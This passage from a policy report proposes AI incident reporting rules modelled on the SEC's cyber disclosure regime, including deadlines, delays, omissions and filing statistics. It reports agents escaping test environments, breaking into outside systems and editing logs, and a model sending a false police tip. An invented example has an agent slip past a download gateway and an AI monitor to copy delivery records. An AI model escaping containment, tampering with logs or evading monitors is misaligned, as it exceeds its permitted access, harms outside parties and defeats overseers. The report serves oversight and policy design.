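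The fast search was the right choice even though it was incomplete. If Anthropic had waited for the fuller account, the public would have learned about the first three break-ins 41 days later. The early disclosure did not prevent the correction, and nothing in it would have led an affected organisation to take a harmful step. An early report can do damage when it gives the wrong cause, because other developers may fix the wrong thing. The first notice should therefore describe what happened and leave out the cause unless the company is confident of it.

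Errors also do less harm when the report is confidential. Much of the worry about early filings under Item 1.05 is that traders will react to vague news. A state official who reads a mistaken notice can read the correction a week later. This is a good reason to set a shorter deadline for a confidential notice than for a public summary.

The other serious objection is that reporting takes time from the people trying to stop the incident. At a small company, one engineer may have to both contain the problem and explain it to the government. The objection is weaker for frontier developers, which have large staffs, and it depends heavily on how much the first report must contain. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists what New York's reporting form must cover: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether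 it involved internal use of the model. Someone outside the response team could probably fill that in after a short conversation with an engineer. The objection would be stronger if a full technical explanation were due within 72 hours.

New York's form is less useful after the initial report. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, a developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to. California's law also makes amendments optional. A developer could therefore send four brief answers and have no duty under the reporting provisions to explain what went wrong.

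### A staged design

Asking for different information at different times resolves most of this conflict. The EU code already does this. A provider sends an initial report within the periods given above, updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submits a final report within 60 days after that. The EU act also lets providers of high-risk systems begin with an incomplete report.

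A US law could use the following stages, along with the earlier proposals for a list of reportable events and a general clause covering events of comparable safety significance.

| Step | Deadline | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to an affected party | 24 hours after the developer identifies it | What the model did, when, and whom to contact |
| Short notice to the regulator | 72 hours after staff learn facts supporting a reasonable belief that a listed event occurred; 24 hours if lives are at risk | The items on New York's form, and whether the event is continuing |
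| Judgment on an event not on the list | 7 days after staff learn the basic facts | The decision and the reasons for it; if reportable, a short notice at once |
| Full report | 30 days after the short notice | Causes, failed safeguards, repairs, and the dates of the event, its discovery and the judgment |
| Updates | Every four weeks until the developer closes the case; corrections within four business days | New findings, and anything in an earlier report that was wrong |

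Notice to an affected party should not depend on how serious the event is. The Philadelphia police needed to hear about the tip even though it would have fallen below almost any threshold for reporting to a regulator.

The SEC's rule has no equivalent of the seven-day limit. A developer that has not decided within seven days whether an unlisted event is reportable would have to send the short notice anyway, and could withdraw it later with an explanation. The federal health rule also combines a flexible standard with a fixed maximum, requiring notice without unreasonable delay and no later than 60 days after discovery. Sixty days would be far too long for AI, because a model can repeat a failure as soon as the next test starts.

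Some developers would respond to the limit by sending a notice about everything they had not finished investigating. This is a drawback, but a regulator can sort through short notices from a handful of companies, and it would learn from the withdrawn ones which kinds of alarm tend to be false.

Even these periods would sometimes be too long. In OpenAI's case, staff found the takeover on 5 July, so a notice would have been due on 8 July, a day after testing resumed. The law should therefore also require a developer to review a listed event before resuming the test.

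The stages would not speed up detection unless developers also had a duty to monitor. Without that duty, a deadline that starts at discovery gives developers a reason not to search their transcripts. A law could require them to keep complete logs of every test in which a model can reach the live internet and to review those logs within seven days. Such a review might have found the Philadelphia tip by 25 July. With the 24-hour notice, the police would then have heard by 26 July, eight days after the model sent the tip instead of 81.

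Anthropic's larger search for break-ins suggests that such reviews are feasible. An initial filter reduced the 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, roughly 2%, for Claude to review. Since an automated review can miss things, people should check samples, including some that the filter discarded. Developers that cannot monitor a test this well could disconnect it from the internet. Anthropic has done this until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these", as quoted in Bot Mutiny.

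## What a report may leave out and when it may be delayed

A report filed on time can still do damage if it shows other people how to repeat the incident. The securities rule lets a company leave some technical details out of its filing without asking anyone, but the company can postpone the filing only if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would be dangerous. An AI law should keep this distinction, because the public loses much less when a notice omits a detail than when there is no notice.

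### Required contents and permitted omissions

Item 1.05 requires a registrant to disclose the material aspects of an incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely material impact on the company. If criminals locked the computers of a listed hospital chain, for example, the chain would have to disclose that this was a ransom attack (its nature), that it hit 40 of 60 hospitals (its scope), and that it began on 3 May and is continuing (its timing). If the attack is likely to cost the chain a material amount of revenue, the filing must include that too.

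Under an instruction to the form, the chain need not describe its planned response, its security systems or their possible weaknesses "in such detail as would impede" its response or repairs. Until the flaw that let the attackers in was fixed, the chain could therefore leave out the name of the affected program. It could not use this instruction to leave out a material theft of patient records, because admitting the theft would not slow the repairs. A separate, older securities rule covers information that the government has classified.

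For AI, this instruction is too narrow, because it covers only details that would impede the reporting company's own response. Suppose a user discovers a prompt that makes several companies' chatbots explain how to produce a nerve agent. Once one developer has fixed its own model, publishing the prompt would no longer impede its repairs, but the prompt would still work on its competitors' models. A developer should be able to leave a detail out of a public notice if it would substantially help someone cause serious harm, whether with that developer's model or another's.

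California's SB 53 lets developers remove text from their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why, and they must keep the full text for five years. Public incident notices should follow the same rules, so that readers know something is missing and an inspector can later check whether the reason was good. However, the notices should not allow removals for trade secrets, since a developer could apply that label to almost anything about how it trains and tests its models.

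### How a company obtains a delay

The delay exception has its own procedure. The FBI published a policy notice and guidance for victims on 6 December 2023, according to the National Law Review, and the Department of Justice (2023) followed on 12 December with *Material Cybersecurity Incident Delay Determinations*. The department mainly considers whether disclosing the incident would be dangerous, rather than whether the incident itself is. An attack on a water company, for example, may threaten thousands of people, but they are usually safer if they know about it. The department also expects that companies can typically describe an incident generally enough to disclose it safely.

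A request goes through four steps:

1. The company contacts the FBI, directly or through another agency such as the Secret Service or CISA, and explains why disclosure would be dangerous.
2. The FBI records the facts, checks its own files, consults other agencies and sends the request to the Justice Department with an evaluation.
3. The Attorney General, or an official acting for the Attorney General, decides whether disclosure poses a substantial risk to national security or public safety.
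4. If it does, the department notifies the SEC in writing, states how long the delay will last, and tells the company.

A company that wants a delay must request it and get the Attorney General's approval within four business days of judging the incident material. The law firm DWT (2023) notes that the company must make its request "immediately" after that judgment. The Justice Department advises companies to contact the FBI well before then, even while they are still investigating. A request does not extend the deadline, so the company must still file on time if the Attorney General refuses or has not answered.

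The Department of Justice expects companies to have good grounds for delaying a report in only a few situations. The attackers may have used a technique for which no fix is widely known, so disclosure could lead to more attacks. The affected system may hold sensitive government information that disclosure would expose to further intrusion. Or the company may be repairing critical infrastructure, and revealing that it knows about the intrusion would undermine the repairs.

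Sometimes a government agency knows of a danger that the company cannot see, for example because police are about to arrest the attackers or because the filing would expose a confidential source. The agency can then recommend a delay itself, if the company agrees. The Attorney General can also delay only part of a filing, so a company might have to disclose when an incident happened but be allowed to delay disclosing what kind it was.

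The table gives the limits for a filing that would otherwise be due on 7 October 2026.

| Period | Longest delay | Ground | Latest filing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | National security or public safety | 6 November 2026 |
| Additional | 30 days | National security or public safety | 6 December 2026 |
| Final additional, in extraordinary circumstances | 60 days | National security only | 4 February 2027 |
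| Beyond 120 days | No fixed limit | The Attorney General indicates that more delay is necessary | Set by the SEC in a special order |

A request for the second period should reach the FBI at least five business days before the first one ends (in this example, by 30 October). If the danger passes early, the Attorney General can end the delay. The company then has four business days from the Attorney General's notice to file, according to SEC staff guidance summarised on the legal news site Mondaq.

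These procedures may change, because the Justice Department promised to reassess its guidelines after CISA finishes the detailed reporting rules under CIRCIA, the 2022 law on critical infrastructure. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reported in late September that companies were still waiting for those rules.

### The delays for AT&T and F5

On 12 July 2024, AT&T filed a Form 8-K that disclosed the first known delay. It had learned on 19 April that someone claimed to have copied its call logs. The thieves had taken records of calls and texts by nearly all of its mobile customers, mostly from 2022, but not the content of those calls and texts. The Justice Department approved a delay on 9 May and another on 5 June. AT&T filed 64 days after the first approval, so it seems to have used nearly all of both 30-day periods. By then the authorities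 had caught at least one suspect.

F5 makes networking products that many companies and government agencies depend on. On 9 August 2025, it learned that hackers working for a foreign state had stolen some of its source code and information about flaws it had not yet made public. The Justice Department approved a delay in disclosure on 12 September, and F5 filed its report on 15 October. It released security updates the same day, and CISA ordered federal agencies to install them.

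F5's case is the better argument for an exception. Other hackers would have learned from a September filing that F5's products had unrepaired flaws worth looking for, before customers could install the fixes. But the delay also meant that for 67 days after F5 discovered the theft, most of its customers had no reason to watch for intruders who might already have known about those flaws.

Outsiders know about these two delays because the companies mentioned them in their filings. There may have been others, since the Justice Department's guidelines do not require it to publish how many requests it receives or refuses. An AI law should require an annual count of requests, approvals and refusals, and the length of each delay.

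### The banks' objection

The American Bankers Association and four other financial groups, which want Item 1.05 repealed, complained in a May 2025 petition that the delay exception is narrow, complicated and interferes with incident response. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright also considers the exception narrow, concluding from the guidelines that most companies with an incident will be unable to get a delay.

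The small number of known delays fits this complaint, but it also fits the Justice Department's view that most filings can be general enough to be harmless. Without a count of refusals, nobody outside the government can tell which explanation is right. The complaint about speed is stronger, because a company in the middle of an attack has to persuade two agencies in less than a week, and one that has never dealt with the FBI will find this much harder than AT&T did.

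In its 2023 release, the SEC rejected suggestions that other agencies should also be able to grant delays, because it needed a single point of contact for the rule to be workable. It had already told companies in 2018 that an ongoing investigation does not by itself excuse them from disclosing a material incident. Another reason to keep decisions about delay outside the company is that a company would most want a delay when the news was worst.

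An AI law could fix the problem of speed without letting the developer decide whether to delay. When a developer requests a delay, the law could automatically postpone the public notice for five business days while officials consider the request. This postponement would do little harm if the regulator and the affected parties already had their own reports, and if a developer could use it only once per incident.

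### Good and bad reasons to delay an AI report

The strongest reason to delay a notice is an unfixed flaw that others could exploit. The notice can usually leave out the flaw, but sometimes even a general description reveals too much. If a developer announced that its agents had escaped through a widely used testing tool, a skilled attacker would know where to look. This danger has grown since the SEC wrote its rule, because an attacker can now have an AI agent search the tool for the flaw.

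A delay on this ground needs a fixed limit as well as a repair schedule, or the developer could prolong it by fixing the flaw slowly. Some flaws have no complete fix. If a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall downloaded copies, so waiting until every copy is safe would mean never telling anyone. Sixty days in total, as in AT&T's case, seems a reasonable maximum.

Delaying a notice does not make dangerous knowledge safer to publish. Suppose a model under test works out a practical way to make a virus spread more easily. The method will be as dangerous in two months as it is today, so the notice should come out on time and leave out the method permanently. The notice can still disclose that the model provided help with a biological weapon and that a safeguard failed to stop it. Even the confidential report should keep the method in a separate file that only a few cleared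 officials can open.

An active investigation is a good reason to delay a report if a human suspect does not know that the police are looking. Someone who has stolen a model's weights might destroy the evidence or sell the weights faster after reading about the theft. This reason is much weaker when a model acted without instructions, because once the developer stops the model, there is usually nobody left to tip off. The developer might need a few days to check that the model left nothing running on outside computers, but it does not need a month.

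Embarrassment does not justify omitting details or delaying a report, because almost every incident worth reporting embarrasses somebody. A pending product launch makes disclosure more urgent, since customers are about to rely on the system that failed. A pending share sale also makes it more urgent. Anthropic published its account of the false police tip on 9 October 2026, before its shares were due to start trading on 19 November. If it had been allowed to wait 60 days after discovering the tip, it could have published the account as late as 27 November, after the first public investors had bought their shares.

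A delay should therefore apply only to the public notice. The regulator would still receive its confidential report on time, and so would anyone whose systems or records the model had accessed. When published, the notice would state how long it had been delayed and who had approved the delay.

### When the government is a customer or a victim

The Attorney General is a reasonable judge of a delay when a criminal gang has attacked a private company. The decision is harder to trust when the government has its own interest in silence, as it seems to have had in AT&T's case. In January 2025, Bloomberg reported that the FBI believed the stolen records included its agents' call logs, which could have exposed informants. The FBI, which evaluates every request for a delay, was probably a victim of the theft. Protecting informants is a very good reason for a delay, but outsiders could not have known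 whether a delay was meant to protect them or to spare the FBI embarrassment.

Agencies can also be slow to admit their own failures. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents* that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, was expected to criticise the Department of Homeland Security for telling Congress late about breaches of its systems. DiMolfetta relied on one unnamed person, so this is weak evidence. It is still relevant because CISA, one of the agencies through which a company can ask for a delay, is part of that department.

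The government can also be a customer. If a military agency used a model that malfunctioned, it might want to hide the failure or its use of the model. The official whom the White House chose to design the reporting process for AI incidents works at the Department of War, which is in this position. Under the Justice Department's guidelines, an agency that wants a delay needs only the company's consent and the Attorney General's approval. The company may willingly agree, and its other customers have no say.

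Officials who regard an incident as fraud, as the White House task force did with the visa applications, might also refuse the developer a delay it deserves, or publish details to punish it.

An affected agency should be able to explain the danger but not take part in the decision. The Attorney General could still approve the first 30 days of a delay, because somebody has to act quickly. If the government was a customer or a victim, a federal judge should decide on any extension, in a closed hearing if necessary. Courts already do something similar when the FBI demands customer records from a company and forbids it to tell anyone. If the company objects, the government has to ask a judge to keep the ban in place. A judge may know little about AI and sometimes need an independent expert, but 30 days is enough time to find one.

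### What the October 2026 practices ask developers to keep

The value of a confidential report depends on the evidence behind it. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that companies currently decide how, when and what to report after an AI breakout. The federal practices published in October are voluntary, so they leave those decisions to companies, but a regulator can use them as a list of what to ask for.

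NIST, NSA and CISA set out ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Developers should collect, keep and analyse evidence during the response stage, and verify containment before they let agents run again. The reporting stage covers affected parties, the government and the public, in that order. According to Hoefer's summary of the records involved, developers should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause and write an after-action report.

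A log is tamper-resistant if nobody can change it without leaving a trace. One way to do this is to send each entry immediately to a separate system that accepts new entries but never edits old ones. Each entry can also include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that altering an entry creates a mismatch with the code in the next one. Such logs matter more for AI than for most software, because the AI under investigation may try to edit them, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

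Two of the technical recommendations make evidence harder to keep unless developers plan for it. The agencies want developers to use single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning machines discarded after each test so that agents cannot leave anything behind for later ones. Discarding a machine can also destroy the evidence on it, so the developer has to copy its contents first. The agencies also want mechanisms that stop agents rapidly. An engineer who shuts everything down at once may lose whatever was in the machines' memory, and should cut the network connection first if that is safe.

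A root-cause analysis explains why the event happened, tracing the immediate fault back to the decisions that allowed it, while an after-action report examines how well the company responded once it knew. A developer might explain a faulty setting very well and still not have noticed that its staff took a day to find the right telephone number.

These practices are not yet a settled standard. NIST still lists monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing among its areas for future work. The practices also do not guarantee an independent investigation, though Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, notes that they encourage developers to work with outside auditors. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that the voluntary investigations of the summer's incidents taught useful lessons but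 left important questions open because their scope was limited. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, but the EU rules do not require an outside investigation either.

### Two reports on one incident

NSA (2026) gives three examples of the harm agents can do: contacting systems they are not supposed to reach, breaking into them, and moving sensitive data out. The following invented case contains all three. Larkspur AI, a developer, is testing an agent on long programming tasks. On 9 March 2027 the agent escapes through a flaw in a download gateway, a program meant to let test machines fetch software only from approved addresses. The agent then breaks into a delivery company's server and copies some records.

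Larkspur sends the regulator a short confidential notice on 13 March. The gateway's maker has not yet fixed the flaw, and other developers use the same product. No delay is necessary, because the public notice makes sense without naming the gateway. The regulator publishes it on 23 March:

> On 9 March 2027, an AI agent that Larkspur AI was testing left its test environment and entered a US delivery company's server. Nobody had told it to do this. The agent copied 1,400 delivery records containing names and addresses. Larkspur discovered the intrusion on 11 March, stopped the test that morning and contacted the delivery company the next day. The delivery company is writing to the people concerned. Larkspur has sealed the copied records as evidence and will delete them after the investigation. It has suspended all similar tests. The agent exploited a flaw in another company's software. We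 have left out the software's name because no fix is available yet. We will publish it when there is a fix, and no later than 22 April.

The notice does not name the delivery company because the company did nothing to deserve the publicity, which might attract other intruders. It lists only the flaw as a cause because Larkspur is still investigating.

Larkspur's full report is due on 12 April, 30 days after its short notice. The table shows what it would contain.

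| Part of the report | Contents in this case |
|---|---|
| Dates | Escape at 02:40 on 9 March; discovery at 10:00 on 11 March; judged reportable at 11:30 that day; delivery company contacted at 09:00 on 12 March |
| Task and instructions | The full instructions. The agent had to repair a shipping program using only approved sources, but the program needed a component that none of them had |
| What the agent did | It found that the gateway would forward requests to any address written in an unusual format, searched the internet for the component, found the delivery company's password in some public code, logged in, and copied the records to use as test data |
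| Evidence | Gateway and network logs from a separate system, the agent's transcript, copies of the test machines, the exact version of the model, and a list of gaps |
| Root cause | The flaw in the gateway; no second barrier behind it; nobody had checked whether the agent could finish the task within its limits |
| Detection | An AI monitor classed the traffic as an ordinary download. A person checking a sample of logs found it 55 hours after the escape |
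| Earlier events | Two similar requests to the gateway in January, which staff had closed as errors |
| Repeat tests | With the gateway repaired and a simulated internet behind it, the agent looked for a way out in 3 of 50 runs |
| Containment | A search for programs, accounts or messages the agent might have left behind, inside and outside Larkspur; none found |
| Repairs and restart | A second barrier, a check that every task is possible, the name of the executive who will approve the restart, and the risks that person must consider |
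| After-action report | The delivery company had emailed Larkspur's general support address about a strange login on 10 March, and nobody read the message until 12 March |
| Still unknown | Whether anyone else used the exposed password |

Several of these entries come directly from the federal practices. The agencies recommend a channel through which outsiders can report incidents, and the unread email is an example of why one is needed. According to Johnson, they also warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor agents, and want executives to hear about the risks before they restart a project. The tests are repeated because an agent may behave differently each time it attempts the same task, so a single clean run after the repair would prove very little. The 3 attempts in 50 suggest that the gateway was only part of the problem.

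The unread email is also what Larkspur would most like to leave out. It shows that the company could have stopped the agent a day earlier, and a regulator might argue that the reporting period started on 10 March. The rules should not let Larkspur omit the email, since disclosing it would not help an attacker. But Larkspur's staff will record it honestly only if they believe the report will stay confidential. An outside auditor with access to the company's mailboxes would make it harder to leave out.

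When the gateway's maker releases a fix on 14 April, the omission is no longer justified. The regulator adds the product's name to the public notice, sends other developers a technical description of the flaw, and warns them about tasks that agents cannot finish within their limits. The delivery company's name, the password and the copied records stay in the confidential file.

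## How companies complied with the cyber rule, 2023 to 2026

Companies have been filing under Item 1.05 for almost three years. Many of the earliest filers reported incidents they had not found to be material. After SEC staff discouraged this in May 2024, companies filed far fewer reports under the item.

### The first filings

VF Corporation, which owns clothing brands such as Vans and The North Face, reported a cyberattack to the SEC on 18 December 2023, the day the duty began. It had detected the attack five days earlier. VF said the intruders had encrypted some of its computer systems and stolen data, including personal data. Its shops were open and customers could still order from most of its websites, but the company had trouble fulfilling orders. VF considered the effect on its operations material and had not yet determined whether the attack would hurt its finances.

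In January 2024, SEC staff asked VF to describe all the material impacts, giving relations with suppliers and damage to its reputation as examples. VF amended its report two weeks later. The company estimated in its *Form 8-K/A* that the thieves had taken the personal data of about 35.5 million consumers, but no bank or payment card details. It also wrote that the disruption was nearly over and that it expected no material effect on its finances. It mentioned suppliers and reputation only in the general warnings at the end.

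VF disclosed the number of people whose data was stolen, 35.5 million, a month after its first report, and it did not treat the theft as a material impact. A report on an AI safety incident should have a separate entry for the number of people affected, which the developer fills in regardless of what the incident costs the company.

Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which sells servers and other business technology, filed disclosures in January 2024. Both had found that Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to Russian intelligence, had been reading some of their employees' email. Microsoft filed a week after detecting the intrusion, and HPE filed 43 days after learning of its own. Both wrote that the intrusions had not materially affected their operations, and neither had determined that a material effect on its finances was likely. In March, Microsoft added that the hackers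 had used information from the emails to reach some of its source code.

Item 1.05 probably did not require either report, since neither company had said that its incident was material. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), a law firm's review of the filings, suggests that early filers may have feared being second-guessed. Their caution helped others, because anyone who read both reports could see that one group was attacking the email of large technology companies. An AI developer that finds its agents exploiting a common testing tool may be just as unsure how serious the problem is, but other users of the tool need to know at once. An AI law should accept such reports and label them as undecided.

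### The staff statement of May 2024

Erik Gerding, then director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, encouraged companies to use Item 1.05 of Form 8-K only for incidents that they had judged material. In *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*, Gerding (2024) suggested another item, such as Item 8.01, for incidents that they had judged immaterial or had not yet judged. He argued that if companies reported everything under Item 1.05, investors might mistake immaterial incidents for material ones and vice versa. He added that he valued voluntary disclosures and did not want to discourage them.

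The statement had no legal force and did not change the rule. A company that disclosed an incident under Item 8.01 before deciding whether it was material still had to decide promptly, and to file again under Item 1.05 if it was.

Companies quickly shifted from Item 1.05 to Item 8.01 after the statement. According to *Lessons Learned* (2025), a review by Debevoise, a law firm that tracks these filings, 17 companies used Item 1.05 before the statement and nine used it between then and the end of 2024. Over the same year, Item 8.01 disclosures rose from six before the statement to 28 after it.

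Most of this looks like relabelling. Between four and five companies a month reported under the two items combined, both before and after the statement, counting only once the three companies that used first one item and then the other. However, smaller companies had to comply with Item 1.05 only from June 2024, so one might have expected the combined rate to rise. The steady total could hide a small decline among the larger companies.

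The filings under Item 1.05 also became more informative. Only two of the 17 companies that filed before the statement identified a material impact in their first report, compared with five of the nine that filed after it. The sample is small, but Gerding appears to have achieved his aim.

The weakness of the new arrangement is that outsiders rarely learn how an undecided case ended. In 2024, only three companies followed an Item 8.01 report with one under Item 1.05. The others may have judged their incidents immaterial or never reached a decision. An AI law that accepts undecided reports should require the developer to close each one with a written decision.

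SEC staff sent 14 comment letters about Item 1.05 filings between 24 May and 26 July 2024. One went to AT&T, which had disclosed the theft of call and text records under Item 1.05 without determining whether the theft would hurt its finances. AT&T argued that an incident could be material without having any material impact to disclose, but the staff disagreed.

AT&T's position is understandable, because investors would want to know that thieves had records of nearly all its mobile customers, even if nobody could yet say what the theft would cost. The dispute arose because Item 1.05 requires companies to address both the importance of the event and its effect on the company. A list of reportable events would avoid this problem.

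### Counting the filings

Anyone can read the filings free of charge, yet the published counts are hard to reconcile.

| Count | Period | Item 1.05 | Item 8.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debevoise, before the staff statement | 18 December 2023 to 20 May 2024 | 17 companies | 6 companies, from January |
| Debevoise, after the statement | 21 May to 31 December 2024 | 9 companies | 28 companies |
| Greenberg Traurig | April 2024 to February 2025 | 15 companies | 26 companies |
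| Debevoise's tracker, as reported by Pape | About two years from May 2024 | 29 companies | 50 companies |

Greenberg Traurig counted 41 companies, leaving amendments out of its count. Debevoise found two companies that identified a material impact only in an amendment, while Greenberg Traurig found no amendment that confirmed one. The two law firms may have applied different tests, because a company can suffer a material disruption to its operations with no material effect on its finances, as VF did. If AI developers had to choose from fixed categories of harm, readers would not have to interpret the wording of each report.

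Filings under Item 1.05 fell by more than half from 2024 to 2025, according to the American Bankers Association and four other financial groups. They argue that companies now rely on Item 8.01 instead, and that this casts doubt on the need for a separate item.

The longer count from Debevoise's tracker doesn't fit that explanation well. Subtracting the 2024 figures leaves about 20 companies under Item 1.05 and 22 under Item 8.01 from January 2025 to roughly May 2026. Combined, that is about two and a half a month, compared with about five a month in the last seven months of 2024. This is rough because the tracker's exact period is uncertain and its method may have changed. But if it is approximately right, companies disclosed less under both items, so Item 8.01 did not make up for the fall in Item 1.05 filings.

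The most recent figure comes from edgar.tools, a commercial site that extracts data from SEC filings. By June 2026 it had 71 filings under Item 1.05. Filings peaked at 15 in the first quarter of 2024, followed by a steady two or three incidents a month. This is about twice the rate implied by Debevoise's tracker, but some of the 71 may be amendments to earlier reports, which the law firms count separately. The site also found only one filing that named a specific attacker, although Debevoise had already found two companies that named Midnight Blizzard. The site is useful for finding filings to read, but its figures are too uncertain to show how many incidents companies disclosed.

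If researchers cannot agree on the number of public filings, they will not be able to count confidential ones. An agency that receives AI incident reports should therefore publish quarterly totals, counting first reports, amendments and withdrawn reports separately.

### How quickly companies filed

Debevoise measured how long the first 26 companies took to disclose an incident under Item 1.05 after detecting it. The mean was 7.88 business days and the median was 4.5. The mean is higher because a few companies, such as HPE, took much longer than the rest.

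Nearly half of the companies filed within four business days of detecting the incident. They must have met the deadline, because a company cannot judge an incident material before detecting it. Whether the others met it depends on when they made that judgment, and most companies leave that date out. In edgar.tools' data, only 12 of the 71 filings gave the date, and nine of those 12 were on time. A company that has missed the deadline has little reason to volunteer the date, so the true share of late filings could be higher than a quarter. Greenberg Traurig found that amendments also left out when the company had learned the new information.

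The fast median may also reflect the type of incident companies report. About 65% of the 26 companies disclosed a disruption to their operations, which Debevoise notes is easier to identify early than damage to finances or reputation. In 14 cases, the company's own efforts to contain or repair the problem caused at least part of the disruption. Customers notice when a company turns off its ordering system, so it may have to explain itself within days whatever the law requires.

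AI safety incidents, such as a model deceiving its testers or an agent quietly copying a password, often leave the developer's products running normally. Lawmakers should not expect a median of 4.5 days for such incidents just because companies achieved it for ransomware. Companies also look faster than they are when speed is measured only for incidents they chose to report. The figures leave out any company that spent four months deciding that an incident was immaterial.

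### Why so few filings

As with the AI-related filings, the low count could mean that companies had few material incidents or that they did not report some of them. If 25 companies file in a year, they might have reported 25 of 30 material incidents or 25 of 250, and the public cannot tell which from the number of filings.

The fall since 2024 is just as hard to interpret. Companies may have stopped reporting incidents that never belonged under Item 1.05, which is what Gerding wanted. They may also have concluded that the SEC was losing interest. Debevoise observed in February 2025 that it was uncertain how much attention the agency would give cybersecurity under its new leadership.

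To separate these explanations, researchers need a list of incidents that does not depend on the companies' judgments of materiality. They could take the breach notices that companies send to state attorneys general, or the names of victims that ransomware gangs publish, and check which of the registrants reported the incident to the SEC. They would still have to decide which of the unreported incidents were material, with less information than the companies had.

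A regulator with access to developers' logs could better estimate how many incidents go unreported. Suppose developers report 12 AI incidents in a year. Auditors search the logs without looking at those reports and find 10 incidents, including four of the 12. If the auditors found the same share of all incidents as of reported ones, a third, there were 30 in total, and the developers left 18 unreported. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The estimate will usually be too low, because the incidents that are hard for auditors to find are also likely to be missing from developers' reports. It would still be far more informative than the number of reports.

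### Whether the filings told investors anything

If a filing contains important news, the company's share price should react. In edgar.tools' data, the shares of 41 of 61 filers fell over the five trading days after an Item 1.05 filing. The median change was a 2.4% fall.

This is suggestive, but the site mentions no adjustment for movements in the wider market. A proper event study estimates how each share price would have moved without the filing, usually from its past relationship with a market index, and subtracts that from the actual change. It would also have to exclude companies that announced poor results in the same week, or whose customers already knew about the attack. Even then, a fall would show only that investors learned something about the company's prospects, so share prices are a poor way to judge whether an AI reporting law protects the public.

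The site also compared annual or quarterly reports from before and after 40 of the filings. Every company had substantively changed its warnings about cyber risk, and in 88% of cases, the company mentioned the incident itself. By contrast, Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies almost never revised their warnings so specifically after an AI incident. The two groups are not directly comparable, because the cyber incidents were mostly serious and the AI ones varied widely. Still, a company that has publicly reported an incident would find it awkward to keep describing the risk as hypothetical. This is another reason to name the AI developer in the public notice, since the developer would then have to address a publicly known event in its later safety documents.

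### Enforcement under older law

The SEC brought several cyber disclosure cases in 2024, but all concerned conduct before Item 1.05 took effect. Debevoise reported in February 2025 that the agency had not yet brought a case under the new rule. The table lists the main settlements.

| Company | Underlying attack | Penalty | What the SEC alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| R.R. Donnelley, business communications | 2021 | $2.1 million | Too few resources for monitoring security alerts, and poor instructions to the contractor that monitored them |
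| Unisys, computer services | SUNBURST, 2020 | $4 million | It described cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew that intruders had taken data |
| Avaya, communications software | SUNBURST, 2020 | $1 million | It mentioned access to a limited number of emails, but not to at least 145 shared files |
| Check Point, security software | SUNBURST, 2020 | $995,000 | It described the intrusion and its risks only in generic terms |
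| Mimecast, email security | SUNBURST, 2020 | $990,000 | It left out what kind of code the attackers took and how many encrypted passwords they reached |
| Flagstar, a bank | 2021 | About $3.5 million | It denied having evidence of access to customer data after learning of the theft |

On 22 October 2024, the SEC announced four settlements with victims of the SUNBURST attack. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code, known as SUNBURST, in an update to network software from SolarWinds, which gave them a way into many of its customers' systems. Commissioners Peirce and Uyeda dissented, arguing that the agency should treat such companies as victims of a crime. They also questioned how useful Item 1.05 disclosures had been.

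These cases partly support Peirce's 2023 argument that the SEC could punish concealment without a new rule. But in most of them, the company had published something misleading. Such a case is much harder to build against a company that has published nothing, and a reporting duty is supposed to fill that gap. A regulator would face the same difficulty with an AI developer that never mentions an incident.

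The Flagstar case has the clearest lesson for AI developers. According to Debevoise, the bank learned on 24 January 2021 that attackers had copied sensitive customer data. The next day it filed a report under Item 8.01 stating that it had no evidence of access to customer information, and it did not correct that statement until 9 February. The SEC found that the people responsible for disclosure had received regular updates, but the bank's procedures did not specify who should judge materiality, which factors to consider or how to record the result. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by announcing that it has "no evidence" of harm while its engineers are still reading the logs. The first notice should state which records staff have and have not checked.

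R.R. Donnelley's case concerned events before anyone considered disclosure. ComplianceHub.Wiki, a compliance website, takes it to mean that the SEC expects companies to send patterns of security alerts, as well as confirmed incidents, to senior staff. When OpenAI responded to the alert of 27 June 2026, on-call staff advised that testing could continue, which shows why this practice would be useful for AI.

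But the SEC's authority to demand such procedures is limited. The SEC sued SolarWinds in 2023, arguing among other things that the company's weak cybersecurity broke a law requiring internal accounting controls. On 18 July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case, holding that the law concerns the accuracy of financial information and does not cover cybersecurity. According to Vaquill, a vendor's legal blog, the court also rejected the claims about the company's report on the attack because the SEC was judging it with hindsight. The remaining claims concerned a "Security Statement" that SolarWinds had published and allegedly knew to be false. On 20 November 2025, the SEC and SolarWinds agreed to end those claims, and the SEC cannot bring them again.

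If lawmakers want AI developers to monitor their tests and pass alerts to senior staff, the statute should require it explicitly. A regulator that has to stretch an older law to cover AI may lose in court, as the SEC did against SolarWinds. The claims that survived in that case also matter for AI developers, because they publish long descriptions of their safeguards. A developer that tells the public its test environments are isolated, when its engineers know that agents have reached the internet, would face much the same accusation as SolarWinds.

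### The banks' petition and extortion

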